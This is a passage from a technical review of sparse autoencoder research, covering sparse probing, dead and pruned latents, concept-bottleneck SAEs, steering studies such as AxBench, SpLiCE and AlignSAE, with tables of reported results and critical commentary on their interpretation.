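Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but the best size probably depends on the amount of training data. On the bird dataset, which has fewer than 12,000 photographs, batch top-k and Matryoshka SAEs with larger dictionaries reconstructed new images less accurately, which suggests overfitting. SAEs trained on millions of inputs may benefit from much larger dictionaries.

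Linear probes trained on the same representations matched the annotations much better than even the best SAEs did, so CLIP and DINOv2 represent more about these attributes than the matched latents capture.

### Searching the latents of an image generator

Another way to test a match is to edit the latents and see whether the image changes. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) does this with SDXL-Turbo, a model that generates images from text. Given the name of an object, the method finds a small group of latents that can add the object to an image or remove it.

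The model generates images of the chosen object and of other objects. A segmentation model then marks the region showing the object in each image. ESSI measures each latent's share of the total activity in the marked regions and ranks the latents by how much larger this share is for the chosen object than for the other objects.

Next, ESSI looks for the smallest group of top-ranked latents that can distinguish regions with the object from the background of the same images. A linear probe using only this group must be at least 95% as accurate as a probe using all the latents. ESSI finds the group size, up to 64 latents, by binary search, trying a middle size first and then halving the remaining range at each step. This is fast, but it assumes that adding latents never makes the probe less accurate.

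ESSI removes the object by rescaling these latents. One version sets the strength of the edit with a second linear probe, without generating more images, while the other tests several strengths and checks the resulting images. The table compares both versions with SAeUron, an earlier method that generates many images to select its latents and strength. An image classifier classified each object as still recognizable or not, and the figures are averages over 20 objects.

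| Method | Strength chosen with | Target object removed | Other objects preserved | Operations per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | Linear probe | 67.6% | 99.0% | 28 trillion |
| ESSI | Generated images | 82.7% | 99.5% | 31 quadrillion |
| SAeUron | Generated images | 93.7% | 98.3% | 250 quadrillion |

Baker reports that ESSI needs about 9,000 times fewer operations than SAeUron, but this applies only to the version that removes the object about two-thirds of the time. The better version needs about eight times fewer operations. ESSI also scored highest for adding objects, again with a strength chosen from generated images.

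Two older ways of selecting latents needed almost the same amount of computation as ESSI and removed objects about as well when a probe set the strength. Most of the saving in computation therefore seems to come from using probes instead of generated images, not from how ESSI ranks latents.

### Sparse probing

Sparse probing trains a linear probe on a small number of latents instead of on the model's activations. If latents correspond to concepts, this should help most when training data are scarce or unreliable, since the probe has fewer irrelevant inputs to learn from.

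In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with five standard methods that used the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B directly. They ran the comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them. The latents came from JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 to 1 million latents.

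For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on a validation set, then measured whether including SAE probes among the options improved results on new data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

SAE probes also gave no advantage on average when the training set had as few as two examples, when only 5% of its examples had the concept, or when up to half of its labels were flipped. They often did worse than ordinary probes when the test data differed in kind from the training data. One latent identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 (0.5 is chance). Its score fell to 0.64 when the test sentences were translated into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase.

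An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why their results differed. The Anthropic study had used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, rather than its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. However, the ordinary probes in this comparison still used only the last token. When ordinary probes could also combine information from all tokens, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

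*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cautions that positive and negative results on classification don't necessarily contradict each other, because the studies differ in how they select latents, combine tokens and train classifiers, and in which alternatives they compare. The comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues shows that the choice of alternative matters, but it doesn't explain every difference between studies.

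A high sparse-probing score is weak evidence that training has found meaningful directions, because SAEs score almost as well when some of their weights are kept at or near random values. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three such versions on language models. In one, the dictionary vectors stayed at their random starting values, and in another, the encoder vectors did. In the third, the dictionary vectors could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values. These SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

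The restricted SAEs weren't entirely random, since training still adjusted their other parts. Even the third version's dictionary vectors could still change considerably, because a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that value.

### Using latents to discover unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that these negative results apply only to using SAEs to act on concepts that researchers have already chosen. A reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, so an SAE is at a disadvantage when the task is to detect a known concept. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought of, which ordinary probes can't do.

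Researchers have used an SAE to study, for example, why some news headlines attract more readers. They trained it on vectors representing the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted engagement and had a language model name them. Each name became a hypothesis, for instance that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful.

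In another example, a language model wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". A latent-like unit for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme, and further experiments confirmed this. Finding the unit didn't require guessing in advance that "rabbit" was the concept to look for.

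Unreliable latents do less harm when researchers use them only to suggest concepts, because they can then label the data for those concepts directly and stop using the latents. The "living room" latent would make a poor detector for French text, but it could still suggest that living rooms matter in a dataset.

The study by Kantamneni and colleagues offers some support for this view. One task was to distinguish human writing from AI-generated text. A latent that did this fairly well responded mainly to punctuation, which revealed that the AI texts more often ended with a period and the human texts with a space. The researchers later found the same flaw in the data with an ordinary probe, by running it on 2.8 million tokens to see which ones it responded to most.

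In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the study, Subhash and Josh say that existing SAE tools made such flaws considerably easier to find. They also expect the ordinary probe to miss a flaw that was only the second or third most useful clue. The same study shows why discoveries need checking. A latent that identified places in Italy with a score of 0.989 was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone browsing the descriptions would have missed it.

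The distinction between known and unknown concepts doesn't explain every result. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some newer studies report good results with known concepts, for example in removing concepts from image generators. They also note that a critic could accept their distinction and still think that acting on known concepts is the more important problem.

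## Weak latents and how they are pruned

Many of an SAE's latents are weak, meaning that they are useless to someone looking for new concepts or trying to change a model's output. A dead latent never activates, and a rare one activates on very few inputs. An uninterpretable latent activates on inputs that share no property a person could name. An unsteerable latent may have a good name, but setting it to a high value doesn't produce the named concept in the output.

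Pruning deletes latents from a trained SAE so that nobody has to name and check them. Each problem needs its own test, and a latent that fails one test can do well on another. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports a latent that was active on only 159 of 500,000 data points. Its description, a raised half of the diaphragm, predicted its activations with an F1 score of 0.97. Across the whole SAE, a latent's activation frequency was not correlated with how well its description predicted its activations.

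### Why latents die

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes two ways a latent can be dead before training begins. Its value before the ReLU may be negative for every input, or, in a top-k SAE, its value may never be among the k largest. Both can happen when all activations share a large average component.

Suppose every activation has the form (10, y), with y between −1 and 1, and the SAE has no offsets. A latent with the encoder vector (−1, 0) always gets −10, which the ReLU turns into zero. A latent with the encoder vector (0, 1) gets y, which is sometimes positive but never above 1. A third latent, with the encoder vector (0.6, 0.8), always gets at least 5.2. If k is 1, the SAE keeps only the third latent for every activation, so the other two are dead. The reconstruction error doesn't update inactive latents, so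 they may stay dead, although some revive as training changes the rest of the SAE.

With the same SAE design and training settings, almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. If 70% of latents are dead, a dictionary of 32,000 has 9,600 working ones.

The usual remedy for dead latents is an auxiliary loss. Let e = h − ĥ be the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Some of the long-inactive latents produce their own reconstruction ê of this error, and training also minimizes ‖e − ê‖². This moves the inactive latents toward whatever the active ones leave out. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs on text embeddings. With k = 64, the auxiliary loss reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216. Raising k to 256 without the auxiliary loss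 reduced it to 374.

Changing the encoder can also reduce the number of dead latents. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) replaces the encoder's dot product with a score based on cosine similarity. Without the auxiliary loss, ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B had 54% to 69% dead latents, depending on the layer, while those with the new encoder had at most 0.1%. With the auxiliary loss, both types had almost no dead latents in the study's main experiments.

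Whether a latent counts as dead or rare depends on how long researchers wait for it to activate. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data, reports that some latents counted as dead in batch top-k and Matryoshka SAEs still activated occasionally.

The number of dead latents also varies greatly by SAE type. Kulkarni and colleagues trained three types with 65,536 latents each on CLIP's image representations. The top-k SAE had 52,965 dead latents (81%), the batch top-k SAE had 56,899 (87%), and the Matryoshka SAE had 4.

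### Removing rarely active latents

Before GPT-4.1 names any latents for M-CBM, De Santis and colleagues remove the dead and rare ones, which are those that activate on fewer training images than a cutoff. They choose the cutoff so that the original image classifier still works almost as well on the SAE's reconstructions.

They measure this with the recovered cross-entropy. Cross-entropy, written L below, is a measure of a classifier's error that is high when the classifier gives the correct category a low probability. They compute it with the original activation h, with the reconstruction ĥ and with an activation of all zeros:

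recovered cross-entropy = 1 − (L(ĥ) − L(h)) / (L(0) − L(h))

The result is 1 if the classifier does as well with the reconstruction as with the original activation, and 0 if it does no better than with zeros. For example, suppose L(h) = 1 and L(0) = 7. If the full SAE gives L(ĥ) = 1.12, it recovers 1 − 0.12/6 = 98%. If pruning raises L(ĥ) to 1.18, the figure falls to 97%. De Santis and colleagues allowed a drop of about one percentage point, but the actual drops were much smaller.

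| Dataset | Latents in the SAE | Concepts in the final model | Recovered before pruning | Recovered after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 512 | 278 | 89.49% | 89.40% |
| Skin lesions | 512 | 73 | 99.58% | 99.41% |
| ImageNet | 8,192 | 2,648 | 97.74% | 97.63% |

The final number of concepts is also lower because De Santis and colleagues merge latents with nearly identical names. Most of the rarely active latents were dead, so removing them couldn't affect the reconstruction of the training images. Labelling images for one concept takes about two minutes and costs $0.14, so using 5,544 fewer concepts for ImageNet saved roughly $780 and 185 hours.

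A limit on average error may not protect latents for rare but important concepts. Suppose a disease appears in one of every 1,000 images, and deleting its latent raises the cross-entropy on those images by 3. The average rises by only 0.003, which in the example above lowers the recovered cross-entropy by 0.05 percentage points. The skin lesion results are somewhat reassuring, because the SAE recovered 96.84% of the classifier's balanced accuracy both before and after pruning, and balanced accuracy gives all seven diagnoses equal weight.

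### Scoring interpretability and steerability

An active latent can still be uninterpretable or unsteerable. Kulkarni and colleagues score each latent's interpretability and steerability, then prune the SAE and add units for chosen concepts. They call the combination CB-SAE. Their interpretability score, I, is the latent's CLIP-Dissect score.

The steerability score, S, measures whether the latent produces the concept it is named after. For a version of LLaVA that uses CLIP's image encoder, they compute it in three steps:

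1. They give LLaVA a blank white image and ask what it shows, in exactly one word.
2. They set the latent to 50 throughout the image's representation and pass the SAE's reconstruction to the rest of LLaVA.
3. They convert LLaVA's answer and the latent's name to vectors with a sentence-embedding model. The cosine similarity of these vectors is the score.

The test has two versions, which either set all other latents to zero or keep them at their values for the white image. Setting a latent named "dishwasher" made LLaVA output "Dishwasher", while setting one named "rubble" made it output "Shadow". The "rubble" latent might reliably control shadows but have the wrong name, so a low S doesn't prove that a latent has no consistent effect.

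Kulkarni and colleagues divided the 65,536 latents of the Matryoshka SAE into four groups. They first counted a score as high if it was above the average for all latents. They then tried lowering the steerability threshold from 0.232 to 0.173, the average score of CLIP's neurons without an SAE.

| Interpretability | Steerability | Latents | Share | Share with the lower steerability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
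| Low | Low | 23,763 | 36.3% | 17.9% |
| High | Low | 13,022 | 19.9% | 9.6% |
| Low | High | 16,403 | 25.0% | 43.4% |
| High | High | 12,348 | 18.8% | 29.1% |

The lower threshold is more meaningful, because the shares based on averages would stay the same if every latent improved by the same amount. By this standard, 73% of latents steered LLaVA better than the average CLIP neuron did, but only 29% were also above average in interpretability.

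The two properties were only weakly related. With the original thresholds, 49% of the interpretable latents were steerable, compared with 41% of the others.

To prune the SAE, Kulkarni and colleagues rank the latents by I + S and keep the top 30,000. For each of the other 35,536, they delete the matching row of the encoder matrix and column of the decoder matrix, which is the latent's dictionary vector. They leave the offset unchanged. They then train the added concept units, partly to restore the reconstruction quality lost through pruning.

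A high score on one property can make up for a low score on the other. For example, a latent with I = 0.05 and S = 0.50 ranks above one with 0.25 for both. The retained latents therefore include many that are not both interpretable and steerable.

### Does pruning improve an SAE?

The retained latents scored much better on average than the discarded ones.

| Latents | Interpretability (CLIP-Dissect) | Steerability, other latents at zero | Steerability, other latents as for a white image |
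|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Discarded | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Retained | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |

Removing the lowest scores from a list always raises its average, so the higher average doesn't mean that any latent improved. Here, the averages of the discarded and retained latents combine to give exactly the original average. The modified SAE's average interpretability is 0.244, and the retained latents alone average 0.238, so deleting latents accounts for nearly all of the gain. The modified SAE's steerability scores, 0.261 and 0.250, are slightly below those of the retained latents alone.

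Pruning can still help someone who wants a shorter list of useful latents. However, many of the deleted latents were important for reconstructing the activations. Kulkarni and colleagues set each latent to zero separately and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. The average increases, in millionths, were:

| Interpretability | Steerability | Average increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 16 |
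| High | Low | 1.4 |
| Low | High | 11 |
| High | High | 3.9 |

Latents that scored low on both properties mattered about four times as much as those that scored high on both. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the low-scoring group as "largely inactive", which is hard to reconcile with this result. Latents with low interpretability made up 61% of the dictionary but accounted for about 89% of the sum of the separate increases. A pruned SAE may be easier to read partly because it leaves out information that the vision model represents but CLIP-Dissect can't name.

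The researchers also compared pruning criteria. In the next table, accuracy is the share of ImageNet images that CLIP classifies correctly from the reconstructed activations. Steerability is the version measured with all other latents set to zero.

| Pruning criterion | ImageNet accuracy | CLIP-Dissect | Monosemanticity | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 74.07% | 0.154 | 0.517 | 0.198 |
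| Interpretability | 73.39% | 0.233 | 0.566 | 0.216 |
| Steerability | 70.99% | 0.167 | 0.520 | 0.288 |
| Both | 73.78% | 0.244 | 0.556 | 0.261 |

Pruning with both scores lowered accuracy by only 0.29 percentage points, while pruning with steerability alone lowered it by about 3. But the researchers measured all three pruned versions after training the added concept units, so the table doesn't show how much pruning alone reduced accuracy.

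In the table, pruning by both criteria gave a slightly higher average CLIP-Dissect score than pruning by interpretability alone. This is unexpected, because pruning by interpretability alone should keep the latents with the highest scores. The added units may explain this, since they count toward the averages and their concepts depend on which latents remain. The switch to a larger CLIP model for grading may also have changed the scores.

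The top-k SAE had only 12,571 live latents, but its pruned version kept about 30,000 and had no dead ones. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute this to the removal of frequently active latents. That is possible in a top-k SAE, because deleting latents that are often among the k largest lets others into the top k. But more than 17,000 of the retained latents would have been dead when the researchers scored them, and it is unclear what a name or an interpretability score means for a latent that no image activates.

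Steerability also depends on which model uses the representation. Kulkarni and colleagues compared steerability scores for LLaVA and UnCLIP, a model that generates a new image from an existing one, and found a correlation of only 0.06 across the 1,329 concepts added as units to both modified SAEs. The comparison didn't cover ordinary SAE latents, and the two models use different versions and layers of CLIP. They also scored LLaVA by comparing a word with the unit's name, but scored UnCLIP by comparing the generated image with images that strongly activate the unit. Still, a latent that looks useless for steering one model may work in another, so an SAE pruned for LLaVA may need to be scored again before it is used with a different model.

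### Steering language models

Researchers also disagree about whether SAE latents are good for steering language models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two instruction-following models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of two layers per model, it took 500 concepts from automatically written descriptions of SAE latents. Each method had to make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

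A separate language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, how closely it related to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so an answer that repeats "baseball" endlessly fails even though it contains the concept. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and tested the best strength on five other instructions.

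Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, with an average score of 0.894 across both models and all layers. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, scored 0.615. The difference-in-means method takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds the resulting direction to the model's activations. It scored 0.239, and SAE latents scored 0.165.

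Choosing latents that detect a concept well did not improve steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to select the best detector for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 (0.5 is chance), but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. The gap was wider for linear probes, which scored 0.940 for detection and 0.098 for steering. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore be poor at adding it.

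In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that researchers were choosing the wrong latents. They project each latent's dictionary vector onto the model's vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it promotes most. Their input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. Their output score measures whether raising the latent's activation makes the 20 tokens more likely.

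To compute the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and look at its predictions for the next token with and without a large increase in the latent. In each case, they find the listed token that the model ranks highest and calculate

P = (1 − r/V) p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the increase minus P without it. For a highly ranked token, r/V is close to zero, so the score is roughly the gain in probability.

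One latent that promotes "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model continue a sentence by mentioning a girl whose hair was a mess. Another, for "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. It had no visible effect at low strength, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

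Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores. A name based on the inputs that activate a latent therefore may not predict the effect of steering with it.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B and kept only latents with high output scores. The table compares their results with those of Wu and colleagues.

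| Method | Source | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, all latents | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all latents | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | Arad and colleagues | 0.338 | 0.454 |
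| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The best filtered results were about three times the original SAE scores and close to LoRA's at layer 20, but prompting still scored about twice as high. Filtering explains only part of the improvement. Scores in the second study were already higher before filtering, possibly because it used different instructions and a different judge model. Within that study, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The new judge didn't rate the competing methods, so their ranking against the filtered SAEs is uncertain.

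Filtering also removes every concept whose latent fails the test, while the other methods are scored on all the concepts. This raises the average in the same way that pruning a vision SAE does. Filtering helps someone looking for any latent that steers well, but not someone whose chosen concept has no latent left. However, Arad and colleagues found in a separate test that removing the same number of latents at random brought no significant improvement, so the output score does identify better latents.

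Poor names may be another reason for the low SAE scores in AxBench. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions often focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced these names with tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They matched a latent to a tag such as "baseball" if the latent was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag but not in other posts. They then kept the 50 best matches among latents with an output score of at least 0.001.

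On several forums, the selected latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Dropping the output-score requirement made only a modest difference, so accurate names seem to matter a great deal. These averages cover only selected latents, and Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each one, as the earlier studies had. They describe steering as "controlled damage" and see it as more useful for checking what a latent represents than for controlling a model in practice.

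Testing latents one at a time can also miss useful ones when feature splitting has divided a concept across several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing only the latents with the highest statistical scores gives suboptimal steering. Latents whose directions closely match a linear probe's tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that including related latents would help, but strict pruning could delete some of these.

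## Tying latents to concepts chosen in advance

An ordinary SAE may have no latent for a concept someone wants to study or control. Kulkarni and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect to name the 65,536 latents of an SAE trained on ImageNet photographs. The names covered only 72.8% of a list of 4,729 concepts relevant to the ImageNet categories.

Researchers can instead reserve some latents for chosen concepts and leave others free to represent the rest of the activation, since any list of concepts is incomplete. SpLiCE, which has no free latents, clearly illustrates this limit.

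### SpLiCE: a dictionary made of words

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) describes each CLIP image vector as a weighted sum of vectors from a fixed dictionary. The dictionary contains CLIP's text vectors for the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of a large web dataset, with near-duplicates removed. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts this dictionary with that of DN-CBM, which learns its directions first and then finds words for them.

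Let z be an image's vector and C the matrix whose columns are the word vectors. SpLiCE finds the weights w, none of them negative, that minimize

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ(w₁ + w₂ + … )

This resembles the loss of an L1 SAE, but the dictionary is fixed and a standard solver finds the weights for each image, so SpLiCE needs no training.

Suppose the vectors for "dog", "beach" and "ball" are perpendicular, and their dot products with an image's vector are 0.8, 0.58 and 0.15. With λ = 0.2, each weight is the dot product minus 0.2, or zero if that is negative. The weights are 0.6, 0.38 and 0, so SpLiCE describes the image as "dog" and "beach". Real word vectors aren't all perpendicular, so each weight also depends on the others. If "poodle" already accounts for most of an image's vector, adding "dog" barely reduces the error, so "dog" may get a weight of zero, even though CLIP would score both words highly.

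SpLiCE doesn't allow negative weights because most concepts have no opposite. No word means negative "tiger", for example, though "night" might pass for negative "day". But CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, so positive combinations of text vectors don't reach the image vectors. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image vector from the images and the average word vector from the words, then rescales everything to length 1.

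With about 5 to 20 words per image, the reconstructed vectors classified images nearly as well as CLIP's original vectors. But their cosine similarity to the originals was often no higher than with a dictionary of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to information in CLIP's vectors that has no meaning in words. The dictionary also lacked some useful words. Many ImageNet categories are species such as the red-breasted merganser, and accuracy rose significantly when the researchers added the category names.

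The word weights can reveal biases in a dataset. In CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the category "woman", and at least 70 of the category's 600 images show women in bikinis, underwear or partly undressed. Users can also edit the weights. Setting those for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero lowered accuracy at detecting glasses in portraits from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%.

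### Adding concept units to a pruned SAE

CB-SAE combines concepts chosen in advance with freely learned latents. After pruning their SAE to 30,000 latents, Kulkarni and colleagues add one unit for each concept on a user's list whose name CLIP-Dissect has not already given to a retained latent. Of the 4,729 ImageNet concepts, about 2,170 got a new unit. Choosing which units to add depends on the names being right. If CLIP-Dissect names a retained latent for stripes "zebra", the method adds no unit for zebras.

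A linear concept encoder uses the activation h to compute a value for each added unit. A linear concept decoder takes the five largest values and adds the corresponding dictionary vectors to the reconstruction from the retained latents. The retained latents don't change during this stage. Training uses three losses, which update different weights.

| Loss | What it compares | Weights it updates |
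|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The activation and its reconstruction | Concept encoder and decoder |
| Interpretability | The concept values and CLIP's scores for the image | Concept encoder |
| Steerability | The concept values computed from the reconstruction and CLIP's scores for the image | Concept decoder |

The reconstruction loss is the usual squared error, which trains the new units to recover some of the information lost through pruning. The interpretability loss uses cosine cubed similarity, as in label-free CBMs, and applies to all the concept values, not just the top five.

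The steerability loss is cyclic because it sends the reconstruction ĥ back through the concept encoder. Suppose a photograph shows a mansion, but the dictionary vector for "mansion" changes ĥ in a way that the encoder doesn't recognize as a mansion. The loss is then high, and training adjusts the dictionary vector but not the encoder, because changing the encoder might make it worse at interpreting the original activations.

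Despite its name, this loss does not involve steering (setting a unit to a chosen value) during training. It also doesn't use the model that will later receive the activations, such as LLaVA, so the same loss works for any such model. However, it only ensures that the concept encoder detects a concept in the reconstruction, not that LLaVA does. Including the loss raised steerability by 2.9%.

### How CB-SAE's units compare

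Kulkarni and colleagues tested CB-SAEs with UnCLIP and two versions of LLaVA. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP activations, and LLaVA-MORE uses DINOv2 activations. Each cell gives the average for the original SAE, then the CB-SAE.

| Model | CLIP-Dissect | Monosemanticity | Steerability, other units at zero | Steerability, other units as for a white image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.154 → 0.244 | 0.517 → 0.556 | 0.198 → 0.261 | 0.203 → 0.250 |
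| LLaVA-MORE | 0.194 → 0.291 | 0.553 → 0.598 | 0.179 → 0.192 | 0.177 → 0.189 |
| UnCLIP | 0.058 → 0.092 | 0.540 → 0.594 | 0.642 → 0.659 | 0.654 → 0.664 |

Every score improved, but steerability rose substantially only for LLaVA-1.5. Kulkarni and colleagues give an average steerability gain of 14.5% across the three models, but the gains in the table average only about 12.2%. They seem to have added LLaVA-MORE's two gains of about 7% each instead of averaging them.

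The CB-SAE for LLaVA-1.5 scored higher on CLIP-Dissect than the original SAE with each of seven different CLIP-type models. However, pruning alone accounts for most of that gain, so the next table evaluates the concept units for LLaVA-1.5 separately. Its last row describes a version that has a unit for every concept on the list and no free latents.

| Units | CLIP-Dissect | Steerability, other units at zero | Steerability, other units as for a white image |
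|---|---|---|---|
| Retained latents in CB-SAE | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Concept units in CB-SAE | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| All units in CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |
| Concept units without free latents | 0.308 | 0.238 | 0.232 |

The concept units were more interpretable than the retained latents but steered LLaVA less well. Setting the unit for "mansion" made LLaVA answer "mansion", but setting the one for "canine" made it answer "computer". The comparison favors the retained latents because they were kept during pruning partly for their high steerability. The concept units also cover concepts the SAE had failed to learn, which may be harder to represent. They still steered better than the average latent in the original SAE.

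Kulkarni and colleagues argue that the SAE is useful by comparing CB-SAE with a version that has no free latents. CB-SAE has higher average steerability (0.261 against 0.238) but lower average interpretability (0.244 against 0.308). However, concept units make up only about 7% of CB-SAE, so these averages mostly compare supervised units with selected latents. The concept units themselves steered no better with free latents beside them. A stronger reason to keep free latents is that they can represent things missing from the concept list, which these scores don't measure.

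### AlignSAE: one latent for each relation

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reserve latents for concepts in a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people so that it could answer questions about each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Each of these six relations between a person and a fact is a concept with one reserved latent, and another 10,000 latents are free. The SAE works on the activation at the last token of a question, just before GPT-2 answers.

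Training has two stages. For 100 epochs, the SAE learns to reconstruct activations without any concept labels. For another 500, it minimizes a sum of four losses:

L = L_SAE + L_binding + 0.01 L_independence + 0.5 L_value

The first, L_SAE, is the ordinary loss for reconstruction and sparsity.

The binding loss uses a softmax to turn the values of the six reserved latents into probabilities, and it is low when the latent for the correct relation has a high probability. For a question about a birth city, if the birth-city latent is 3 and the other five are 0, its probability is e³/(e³ + 5) ≈ 0.80 and the loss is −log 0.80 ≈ 0.22.

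The independence loss penalizes any covariance between reserved and free latents. Without it, free latents could also represent the relation, and changing the reserved latent would alter only part of the information about the relation that GPT-2 uses.

The value loss measures how well a small auxiliary network predicts the first token of the answer from the value of the correct reserved latent, so a single number has to help distinguish, for example, 341 universities. Yang and colleagues say this loss ensures that the latent is sufficient to predict the answer, but in their ablation it was still 3.41 after both stages, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 3%.

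Their main measure is diagonal accuracy, the share of questions for which the correct reserved latent has the highest value among the six, averaged over the relations. Chance is 16.7%. The table compares layer 0 with layer 6, the best of GPT-2's 12 layers. New wordings are question templates that weren't in the SAE's training data, such as "What is her alma mater?" instead of "Where did she go to college?"

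| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal accuracy, training questions | 23.2% | 100% |
| Diagonal accuracy, test questions | 23.8% | 100% |
| Diagonal accuracy, new wordings | 16.5% | 91.2% |
| Swap success | 4.0% | 84.7% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.000065 | 0.074 |

The reconstruction error was about 1,100 times higher at layer 6, which Yang and colleagues attribute to enforcing the reserved latents. However, they measured the error on raw activations, whose size can differ between layers, and didn't compare it with that of an unsupervised SAE at layer 6, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from supervision.

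### Swapping one relation for another

Swap success measures whether the reserved latents can control GPT-2's answers. The researchers ask about one relation and add the dictionary vector d of another to the activation:

h′ = h + αd

The swap succeeds if GPT-2 gives the same person's correct answer for the other relation. In one example, GPT-2 answered a question about a birth date with "24, March, 1964". With the vector for "university" added at strength α = 2, it answered "Wesleyan University".

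At layer 6, swaps succeeded 54% of the time with a strength of α = 1, 85% with α = 2 and 23% with α = 10. A strength of about 2 worked reliably across the middle layers, from 5 to 8, but control was weaker in the early and late layers.

When a swap failed, the wrong answer was still of the requested type 75% of the time with α = 2 and 83% of the time with α = 10. For example, one swap from university to major produced "Geography" for a person who had studied physical therapy. A strong intervention seems to set the type of answer while disrupting GPT-2's recall of the specific fact.

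Yang and colleagues give two different success rates for these single-fact questions. In their main results, they report 84.7% for layer 6 with α = 2. In the abstract, they report 94.8% for "1-hop" questions, meaning those that involve one relation, but don't specify the layer or α. The 84.7% figure is safer to cite because its setting is known.

They also removed each of the three added losses in turn and reported swap success at whichever strength worked best.

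| Version | Diagonal accuracy, new wordings | Swap success | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 91.2% | 84.7% | 2 |
| No binding loss | 16.7% | 5.3% | 0.1 |
| No independence loss | 68.9% | 4.6% | 10 |
| No value loss | 17.2% | 72.0% | 100 |

Without the independence loss, the reserved latents still identified most relations but had almost no control over the answer. Removing the value loss reduced diagonal accuracy almost to chance, even though the binding loss, which trains for it directly, was still in place. Swaps still worked fairly well at a very high strength.

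Skipping the first stage hardly affected diagonal accuracy on held-out questions, which was 97.0% without that stage and 95.4% with it. But skipping it raised the reconstruction error by 61% and made the free latents much more redundant.

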